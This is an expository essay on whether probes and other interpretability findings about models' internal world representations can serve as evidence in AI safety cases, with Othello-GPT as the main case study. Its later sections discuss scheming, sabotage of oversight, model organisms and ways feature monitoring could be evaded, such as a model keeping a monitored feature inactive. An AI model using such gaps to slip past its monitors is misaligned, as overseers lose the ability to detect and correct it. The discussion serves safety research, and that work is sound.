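# Internal world representations as evidence in AI safety cases

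## What are a safety case and an internal world representation?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. British operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have begun to adopt the method. An internal world representation is activity inside a neural network that varies systematically with the state of the situation the network is dealing with, such as the positions of pieces on a game board. The practical question is whether showing that a model correctly tracks the world around it gives a safety reviewer any reason to trust it.

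### Where safety cases come from

Safety cases grew out of accidents in Britain. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, which Parliament revised in 1965, introduced licensing and required operators to produce a safety case. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways did so in 1994, when privatisation split the network among many companies. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, connect this history with a change from prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator gives manufacturers a list of technical requirements, to goal-setting regulation, in which it specifies the result it wants. The operator must then show, by argument and evidence, that the plant achieves that result.

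"Acceptably" has a legal meaning in Britain. Since a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board over an employee's death, operators have had to reduce a risk unless the sacrifice required would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A safety case can therefore allow some risk to remain.

In aviation, European air traffic management uses safety cases to obtain regulatory approval, but aircraft certification does not require them, and flying is still extremely safe. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. The written case can also become an end in itself. After the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 criticised both how engineers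 had built the safety case and how assessors had checked it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A common way to structure a safety case is the claims, arguments and evidence scheme. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, such as that a model cannot perform a certain harmful task. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence. Large claims break down into smaller ones, so the case forms a tree with the claim about safety at the top and the evidence at the leaves.

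*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example of how one branch of a safety case can depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. Engineers run random tests on a control system and want to claim that the test process is sound. This requires three smaller claims: that the test procedure is sound, that the software being tested is the software that will run in the plant, and that the "oracle", which judges whether each output was right, is sound. As evidence for the oracle, the engineers offer its good record on the previous version of the system. But if the requirements have changed since then, that record isn't evidence of how well the oracle judges outputs against the new ones.

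A safety case covers one use in one environment because its evidence comes from only some conditions. A car that is safe on a road may be dangerous on rough ground. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider strong assurance feasible for automatic emergency braking if the claim concerns only forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. In other conditions, the same system may brake needlessly or cause a rear-end collision. A case's operating conditions are the situations its safety claim covers.

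Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers should start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they decommission the system. They criticise much of the work on advanced AI for starting with a finished model and then looking for reasons to release it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that the tests before release are only one step among many.

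### Assurance 2.0 and its defeaters

In an ordinary safety case, the smaller claims usually support the larger one without guaranteeing it. Assurance 2.0, a framework Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, requires them to guarantee it wherever possible. In the testing example, engineers would also have to claim that the three conditions cover every way the test process could fail, and find evidence for that claim. This makes the author write down the assumptions behind each step, so doubts about them are less likely to stay hidden.

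In this framework, a defeater is a specific doubt of this kind that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference that links them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater gives a reason to think the evidence is unreliable, and an undercutting defeater exposes a flaw in the inference. Bloomfield and Rushby use these labels slightly differently and count inadequate evidence as undercutting.

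Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case when "no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion". Engineers search for defeaters, and for each one they either show that it fails on closer analysis or change the system or the argument to remove it. Some doubts will remain, and these are acceptable if somebody has examined them and consciously decided to accept them. A case fails the standard if there is a doubt that nobody has noticed or addressed. Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, which they assess by comparing how likely the evidence would be under each.

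*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a draft case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the draft is that incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day, and a defeater challenges the evidence for this claim. Reviewers must either see the defeater answered or openly accept it as a remaining risk. If the doubt is significant and nobody can reduce it, the case fails. The framework sets no threshold for acceptable residual doubt, so practitioners have to set one for their own system.

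### Looking inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are called its activations. When a language model processes the sentence "The film was dreadful", every layer produces a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, and nobody assigned those numbers a meaning in advance.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. To build one for sentiment, researchers record the model's activations on thousands of film reviews, label each review as positive or negative, and train the probe on most of them. If it then labels the remaining reviews correctly, sentiment is decodable from the activations. Researchers usually keep the probe very simple, often a weighted sum of the activations, so that it can do little computation of its own.

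Decodable information may have no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, researchers intervene by changing activations during a run and observing the output.

In ablation, researchers remove part of a model's internal activity to see how its output changes. For example, they might set to zero a group of activations that seems to encode whether a noun is singular or plural. If the model then starts to write "the keys is on the table", its subject-verb agreement depended on that group.

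In patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying some activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer to "Paris", those activations carried information that the answer depends on.

Steering pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, or fixes them at a chosen value, to change its output predictably. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose value tracked the sentiment of the text. By changing the value at which they fixed this unit, they could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

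A sparse autoencoder is useful when researchers do not know what to look for. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of many features, with only a few active at once. A sentence about a bridge in San Francisco might activate a handful of features out of many thousands, including one that responds to bridges in general. Researchers label that feature "bridges" after inspecting the texts that activate it, so the label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

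### What counts as a world representation

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" lacks a precise definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) try to supply one in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, using a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. The world is a living room. A camera takes an image of the room, and a network turns the image into activations and then into motor commands. The model of the world is the robot's state on a floor plan, which is much simpler than the room itself. Under their definition, the network contains this model if a simple function can recover the state from the network's activations.

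In symbols, let *w* be the state of the room, α the camera, *f*₁ the part of the network that produces the activations, and *g* the probe. Let φ be the function that takes the real room to the robot's state on the plan. The condition is

φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))).

The camera, network and probe together must give the same answer as surveying the room and marking the plan by hand. Real networks meet this condition only approximately. Both φ and *g* must come from a class of simple functions fixed beforehand, because otherwise one could choose any *g* and call its output the model.

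This definition concerns the present state of the world and does not require the network to predict anything. Elsewhere, "world model" often means a simulator that engineers build on purpose. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a large network to imitate a game environment and then a small controller that uses it to act. *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same main title, similarly defines the term as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how an agent's actions affect it. Self-driving cars contain a comparable explicit model of the road layout and traffic, and a separate safety monitor can check a proposed manoeuvre against it. Engineers know where such a model is because they put it there, but they still have to show that it is adequate. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that a model may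 learn that poor visibility goes with collisions without showing how safety changes when visibility deteriorates. By contrast, the representations that interpretability researchers study arise during training without anyone specifying them, as in Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves.

A subtler mistake is to treat mere correlation with the input as a world model. Activations are computed from the input, so whatever the input already reveals about the world is likely to leave a trace in them. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function recovers it directly from the input. For example, simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough picture of geography, so finding the locations of cities in a language model with a probe does not by itself show that the network worked them out. Li and colleagues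 add a parallel condition for the output, so finding sentiment inside a network whose task is to rate sentiment does not count as finding a learned world model.

Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether the network must also use the information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of positions. On the most permissive one, common in machine learning, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. A stricter view requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a format the system could use. The retina's signals, for example, contain an object's identity, but the brain must process them much further before that identity is easy to read off. The strictest view, which many philosophers lean towards, requires actual use, meaning that the state has a causal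 effect on what the system does. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) draws a comparison with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although nothing in the tree uses them as a record.

Li and colleagues give one definition for containing a world model and a further one for containing a world model that has causal influence. They imagine a network that has a perfect world model in one half of its activations, but whose later layers use only the other half. A probe would find the world model, but this finding would be useless for predicting or controlling what the network does.

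The dispute matters for safety because a reviewer wants to be able to say that a model misrepresents the world. Baker and colleagues point out that the permissive view gives no basis for saying this. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right, yet the visual signals carry as much information as before. Calling this a misrepresentation requires an account of what the information is for. Not everyone includes this in the definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts something close to a requirement of use but does not make the possibility of misrepresentation a separate criterion. The weaker definition is a more convenient starting point for an evidence review because it leaves use and accuracy as claims that somebody has to demonstrate.

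### Why internal evidence attracted interest

Developers and regulators became interested in internal world representations as evidence because the traditional grounds for a safety case are hard to obtain for AI. Engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification, but Lee and colleagues observe that developers discover what a large model can do after training it. Tests cover only a fraction of the inputs the model may receive. Demand for safety cases has also grown. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda in 2024. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) recalls a principle of British nuclear regulation that the people who accept a risk should understand it, and regards the safety case as the means of showing that they do. A table of test scores gives little of this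 understanding. Lee and colleagues already list "mechanistic" evidence, about a system's internal workings, alongside tests and field data. Such evidence is most attractive for situations that the tests did not contain, because the crucial question, according to Li and colleagues, is often whether good performance has any chance of carrying over to them.

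## What steps lead from an internal finding to a safety claim?

A probe that reads a fact about the world from a network's activations supports a safety claim only with further premises. Suppose a driverless vehicle carries pallets around a warehouse where people also work, and a neural network sets its speed from a camera feed. The safety claim is that in this warehouse, at up to two metres per second, the vehicle stops before it reaches a person in its path. Researchers train a probe on the network's activations and find that it recovers the position of anyone nearby. The manufacturer wants to cite this result in the safety case.

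### The premises and their defeaters

1. The person's position is decodable from the activations. This is what the probe result appears to show, but the researchers may have filmed only near the loading doors, where people stand in the same few spots. A probe could then score well by learning where those spots are.

2. The decision to stop depends on the represented position. The network might instead stop for anything large and close, crates and people alike, and fail to stop for someone lying on the floor. Only an intervention would reveal the difference.

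3. The represented position matches the real one. Suppose staff labelled the training data by looking at the camera's own images. A worker hidden behind a shelf is then missing from the labels as well as from the activations, and the two agree perfectly about an aisle that isn't empty.

4. The match holds across the operating conditions. The researchers may have recorded by day, while the vehicle also works a night shift under dim lamps.

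5. The resulting action is safe. The network may locate the person correctly and brake in response, but start braking at three metres when a heavily loaded vehicle needs four.

6. The finding adds to what tests already show. If the manufacturer has staged ten thousand encounters under the same conditions, the probe result may be exactly what everybody expected.

The first five of these must all be true for the argument to work. The sixth concerns how much the finding is worth to a reviewer who has already seen the tests. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the first five and treats them as independent, her confidence in all five is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. To be 95% confident in all five, she needs about 99% confidence in each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the same arithmetic to a fragment of a case about cyberattacks. Each of the fragment's seven components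 needed 99.3% confidence, and the paper expresses doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about an uncertain future. Several independent arguments for the same claim might ease the problem. If any of the five is false, the vehicle may still stop for people for some other reason, but the probe result gives no grounds for believing that it will.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) separates perception from action in a similar way. It presents a safety case for SimLingo, a system that drives from camera images and follows instructions in ordinary language. One goal is that the system processes the images correctly. Another, which needs its own evidence, is that it rejects dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse when someone is behind the car. The paper also lists nine driving situations, including overtaking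 and reversing, and states that the system runs in a simulator with a camera as its sensor.

### Why a good world representation does not imply safe aims

The premise that the resulting action is safe needs the most argument, because a more accurate picture of the world does little to support it. A system's actions depend on both what it represents and what its training has shaped it to achieve. Suppose the manufacturer trained the warehouse vehicle with a large reward for fast deliveries and too small a penalty for near misses. An accurate estimate of a worker's position would then let the vehicle pass ten centimetres from her at full speed, whereas it would have had to slow down with a vaguer estimate.

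A theorem about general agents gives the point a sharper form. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which an action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′* with some probability *P*. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and the agent chooses actions. Let *n* be the largest number of successive sub-goals it can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, so that it achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible agent would. Then anyone who can observe how the agent acts on different goals can calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

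|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The procedure repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. A competent agent tends to pursue the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choices can be used to estimate the probabilities of outcomes in the environment. For an outcome with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error in the estimate is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals and about 0.05 if it can handle 201. These estimates form a predictive model of the environment, whereas a probe for a person's position tests only for that position.

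Richens and colleagues note that an agent could use a world model to pursue "any well-defined objective". They also compare their method, which derives a world model from behaviour and goals, with two older ones. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a world model. Each method needs two of the three as input, so a reviewer who has only the world model cannot work out the goal.

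The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. It shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not whether the agent uses that model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumptions, though the estimate is less accurate for agents that act partly at random. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need to learn a world model. Accurate world models therefore accompany competence at long tasks, where bad aims could also do the most damage.

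Evidence that a model represents the world well weakens some safety claims. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model lacked either enough stealth or enough situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. If researchers found an accurate representation of those circumstances in Gemini's activations, and the model used it, DeepMind's case would be weaker. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) add in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that situational awareness makes a product more useful. The developer is therefore working to increase a capability whose absence the case relies on.

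On the other hand, plenty of harm comes from ignorance or error. A vehicle that fails to register a worker may hit her whatever its aims are. Barrett and colleagues warn that mundane unreliability could cause severe harm, citing the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Richens and colleagues also see a benefit for oversight, because people could extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans. The warehouse vehicle can do little except steer and brake, so failing to register people is probably the larger danger, and an accurate representation is on balance reassuring. A similar finding in a general agent that writes code and sends messages leaves its aims unknown and suggests that it could do more harm if they were bad.

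### Weighing a finding by its likelihood ratio

A reviewer also has to decide how far a finding should change her mind. Bloomfield and Rushby require each step from evidence to claim to cross a threshold of credibility, which engineers can assess with a confirmation measure, a number for how strongly the evidence favours the claim. A simple one is the likelihood ratio,

P(E given C) / P(E given not C),

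where C is the claim and E is the finding. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it.

In an invented example, tests have left a reviewer 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) that the warehouse vehicle stops for people throughout its operating conditions. Researchers then report that they can decode a person's position from daylight recordings. The probability of this result is 0.95 if the vehicle is safe and still 0.80 if it is unsafe, because an unsafe vehicle might fail only at night or only with a heavy load. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the odds to 4.75 to 1 and the reviewer's confidence to only about 83%.

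Suppose the researchers had instead tested the vehicle at night, with people crouching or half hidden, and had shown that changing the represented position changes whether the vehicle stops. A safe vehicle would again give this result with probability 0.95, but an unsafe one with probability only 0.20. The ratio of these probabilities is now 4.75, which raises the odds that the vehicle is safe to 19 to 1 and confidence to 0.95. This finding raises confidence more than the first only because an unsafe vehicle is less likely to produce it.

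A final confidence of 0.83 can look like decent support for the claim, although the reviewer already had 0.80 before anyone trained a probe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* therefore looks at the change in confidence, which is about 0.03 for the daylight finding and 0.15 for the night-time one. It also gives a formula for a second piece of evidence, E₂, that arrives after a first, E₁:

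P(C given E₁ and E₂) / P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁).

The second piece of evidence adds most when the claim makes it likely but the first piece alone left it in doubt. Let E₁ be the vehicle's test record. Given E₁, the daylight and night-time results each have probability 0.95 if the vehicle is safe. Averaging over safe and unsafe vehicles, the reviewer expects the daylight result with probability 0.92, so seeing it multiplies her confidence that the vehicle is safe by only 0.95/0.92, or about 1.03. She expects the night-time result with probability 0.80, so seeing it multiplies her confidence by 0.95/0.80, raising it from 0.80 to 0.95.

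In practice, reviewers rarely have a sound basis for such numbers. Barrett and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to DeepMind's case, but the main text of their review gives verbal grades instead of point estimates, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that DeepMind's tests moderately confirm that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly confirm that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites an interview study in which 13 of 19 practitioners held negative views of quantitative methods and one held a positive view. Reviewers who cannot estimate P(E given not C) can still ask whether an unsafe vehicle would have given the same probe result, and for the daylight recordings it easily could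 have.

### Three kinds of claim

The premises that matter depend on how the safety case uses the finding. The most modest use is to show that a model represents a given state and acts on it, for example that the warehouse network stops because it represents a person ahead. Researchers can show this with positive results, by finding the representation, changing it, and observing that the behaviour changes too. The claim then covers only the conditions they tested, and turning it into a safety claim requires the premises about other conditions and about safe action.

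A developer might instead use the probe as a runtime alarm that triggers an emergency brake when it detects a person in the vehicle's path. The network doesn't have to use the information for this to work, but the readout must be correct, come early enough, and not raise too many false alarms. At ten readings a second, an eight-hour shift produces 288,000 readings, so an error rate of one in a thousand on an empty aisle would mean almost 300 false alarms per shift. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a related distinction in its plans for safety case research, between using interpretability only to detect misalignment, with a red team (people who try to defeat a safety measure) or other evidence to support its accuracy, and using it to remove the misalignment.

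Absence claims are much harder to support. One example is the claim that nothing in the network makes it ignore people who wear a particular logo. This claim covers every mechanism that could have that effect, but a probe only looks for a property that somebody has specified in advance. The evidence is usually a search that found nothing, and AISI points out that such evidence needs a positive argument that the search was reliable.

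How much an empty search should reassure a reviewer depends on how likely the search was to find a real defect. Suppose a search never reports a defect that isn't there, but would find a real one only 20% of the time. It comes up empty with probability 1 if the network has no defect and with probability 0.80 if it has one. If the reviewer was 80% confident that there was no defect, an empty result raises her confidence only to 83%. If the search would find a real defect 95% of the time, the same result raises it to almost 99%. But researchers need examples of the defect to measure the detection rate, and for a rare or unfamiliar defect they may have none. Behavioural tests don't solve this problem, because a defect may appear only on inputs that nobody tried.

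### Anthropic's interpretability sketch of 2024

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a 2024 Anthropic post by Roger Grosse, is an early attempt to build a safety case partly on internal evidence. It concerns hypothetical models at AI Safety Level 4, a tier in the company's safety policy for models that could cause catastrophic harm. A developer can no longer argue that such a model is too weak to be dangerous, so the developer has to address sabotage, the possibility that the model deliberately undermines its own evaluation or oversight. The sketches are hypothetical examples, not official policy, and Grosse acknowledges that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

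One of the sketches relies on interpretability. Researchers would use a sparse autoencoder or a similar method to find features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. The developer would monitor these features during deployment and return to a weaker model if they became active more than a handful of times. Researchers would also steer features to see whether the model behaves differently when it treats a situation as a test. To check the whole method, a red team would try to train a deliberately misaligned model, called a "model organism", and get it past the monitoring.

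The sketch's central claim is that the model cannot commit sabotage without setting off the feature monitoring. The runtime alarm therefore depends on there being no way to commit sabotage that leaves all the known features inactive. The proposed evidence is that model organisms stop misbehaving when researchers ablate a feature.

A LessWrong commenter on the post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* considered this evidence far too weak, because another combination of features might produce sabotage, researchers might have missed relevant features, or the mechanism might not consist of features at all. The commenter also expected the evidence to weaken as models become more intelligent and find more ways to commit sabotage.

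The objection is logically sound, since an ablation shows only what one model needed in the cases tested. But how much confidence the evidence still deserves depends on the model organisms. Another participant would be more than 80% confident of catching any particular attempt if the same feature were necessary for misbehaviour across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers found it without much tuning on those examples. The participant doubted that anyone would find such a feature. Under the sketch, researchers would use only three model organisms, and one commenter put the chance that the monitoring would still fail completely in deployment at roughly a third. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook estimate for small samples, gives a one-in-five chance of failure after three successes in three trials. Either figure is far too high where the possible harm is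 catastrophic.

A model might also learn to keep a feature inactive. The post called this implausible unless training gave the model some signal to learn from, but acknowledged that a real safety case would have to justify the assumption. A commenter proposed testing this directly by asking models to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating their Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, and seeing whether larger models do this better.

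Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find the features of high concern. A sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and the features of high concern must almost never occur in ordinary use, because the developer would withdraw a model in which they did. Researchers can film as many people as they like in the warehouse, but they have no collection of genuine sabotage attempts by the model under review.

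Goldowsky-Dill considered several substitutes. Researchers could train the autoencoder on an earlier version of the model, before safety training, or on transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write itself, and hope that the features carry over. They could instruct the model to misbehave, but a model fit for deployment should still refuse to do anything catastrophic. Features of lesser concern might be easier to find, and a deception feature that activates when the model plays a dishonest car salesman might also activate when it vouches for code that it has backdoored. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could probably show that such transfer was likely, but would struggle to become highly confident of it. A reply on behalf of the post agreed that the problem was open and perhaps unsolvable for single features, but suggested that a combination might work better, such as an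 active feature for harmful intent together with an inactive one for attributing the thoughts to a fictional character.

Anthropic organised the argument differently when it assessed models it had deployed. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about that work, Bowman (2025) said his team had expected to make separate arguments from the model's capabilities, its alignment and the controls around it. That did not quite work for current models, so they defended a few dozen smaller claims and combined them to address nine pathways to catastrophic harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that the models of the time had no hidden malign intentions, but he did not think his team could rule out rare failures in which something in the context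 makes a model depart from its normal behaviour.

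## What have researchers found when they looked for world state inside models?

Networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence often contain a description of the underlying situation that researchers can read. The best-documented example is Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The rules determine what is on the board after every move, so researchers can check exactly whether what they read from the network is correct. They can also change the network's representation of the board and work out what it should then predict. Findings from language models and simulated environments involve more complex situations, but more of them rely on probes alone.

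### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves gives the square of each new disc but leaves out the colour changes, so a reader has to work out the current board to know which moves are legal.

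Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or any information about a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this low error rate, because a version that never saw a game starting on C5, one of the four possible openings, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

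The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A probe built as a small two-layer network misclassified 1.7% of squares when reading the model's seventh layer. The same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% on an untrained network. This comparison is needed because even a network with random weights preserves some information about the input moves.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare decodable but unused information to the ripples from block letters thrown into a pond, which might reveal the word although the pond does nothing with it. To find out whether Othello-GPT was like the pond, Li and colleagues edited the board. To turn a white disc on E6 black, for example, they took the activations *x* and adjusted them in small steps,

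*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board and α is the step size. They repeated this at successive layers, because after an edit to one layer the next layer could restore the original colour.

The researchers compared the legal moves on each edited board with the same number of the network's most probable moves. They counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed, so one wrong move counted as two errors. Over 1,000 test positions, the average was 0.12 errors, which means the network's predictions matched the edited board perfectly in at least 94% of cases. Without the edit, the average was 2.68. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the average for these fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the board state can be decoded from the network and that the network uses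 it, because the predictions followed the edited board even when no game in the training data could have contained it.

### Why the first linear probes failed

Li and colleagues also tried linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations. The probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than their error rate of 27% to 29% on an untrained network. The researchers concluded that the trained network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

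Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and this label switches every turn. Suppose one number in the activations, *m*, is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another, *t*, is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe cannot reproduce this product from a weighted sum of *m* and *t*, but a two-layer probe can. When Nanda and colleagues trained their linear probe to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of colours, its best accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. This coding suits the task because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

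The discovery also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added a single direction to the activations at each layer,

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*,

where *v* is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Changing the owner of a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73 without an edit. They also found that the network marks which discs have just changed colour, and that altering these marks changes its predictions.

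For a safety reviewer, the failed probes are as instructive as the successful ones. The network represented the board in almost perfect detail, but a team that had tried only linear probes for black and white could have reported no clear representation, because the network coded the board in a way the team had not thought of. A claim that a model lacks some less familiar property could be wrong for the same reason, and there would be no rulebook to suggest that the probes had missed something.

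Even Othello-GPT seems to have several ways of finding legal moves, only some of which use its internal representation of the board. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct set of legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. This may be because few squares are empty late in the game and most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut often works. Yet edits to the board representation still worked in this phase, with 0.112 errors on average compared with 1.988 without them.

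In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello models with one to eight layers and found that a model can contain a readable board without using it to predict moves. A linear probe recovered the board from the smallest model about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer model, where it was right about 91% of the time. The smallest model predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, but its predictions did not respond when the researchers edited its internal board. Four layers were enough for these edits to change the predictions.

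In the eight-layer model, Hazineh and colleagues could change the predictions by editing the middle layers but not the last two, although the probe was 99.5% accurate there. The last layers probably still encode the board after the network has finished using it. A manufacturer that probed the last layer would measure high accuracy for information that no longer affects the output. Hazineh and colleagues had less success late in the game than Nanda and colleagues, possibly because they edited one layer at a time and Nanda and colleagues edited many.

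### The board in seven other models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's rate of illegal predictions fell below 0.1%. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello.

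Yuan and Søgaard took the activations of two models on the same games and looked for a linear mapping that would align them, rather than probing for individual squares. After alignment, the average similarity between pairs of models ranged from about 69% to 97%, where 100% means the activations point in exactly the same direction. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes.

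That seems too generous. All the models received the same moves, so some similarity would be expected even if none of them represented the colours. The comparison also used versions trained on only 20,000 games, which still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on the random games. High similarity between such models cannot show that they share an accurate representation of the board. The study adds good evidence that many architectures can learn to predict legal moves, but its evidence that they represent the board involves no intervention and is weaker than the evidence for the original Othello-GPT.

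### One procedure or many local rules?

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that Othello-GPT tracks the board by combining many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. A person following a game would instead apply one general rule to each move. One of the network's rules applies when the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but the rule also fires when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move. Later layers then correct the mistake.

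The report found the same piecemeal organisation in the step from board to moves. Othello has 1,036 local patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, and individual neurons in three of the later layers detected about 75% of them almost perfectly. Ablating such neurons usually lowered the probability of the associated move, but only by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corner and edge squares are more likely to be legal late in the game.

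In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron, using a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how active the neuron would be. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the fifth layer. When the researchers replaced rule-like neurons with the output of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well, but when they removed the neurons, its performance dropped sharply.

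In a finer test, Singh and colleagues ablated the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal, such as a particular diagonal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its former value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. This difference shows that the neurons do what their trees describe. But the move's probability usually did not collapse, so the network must have other ways of recognising that the move is legal. Singh and colleagues also cite work on "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not follow rules of this kind.

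The interim report could not rule out a compact general procedure working alongside the local rules. A commenter doubted that a network of this type could do what a person would do, which is to update the previous board after each move. The network finishes computing the board for one move too late to feed it into the early layers that process the next move. It has to reconstruct the board from partial results, and many overlapping rules may be a sensible way to do so.

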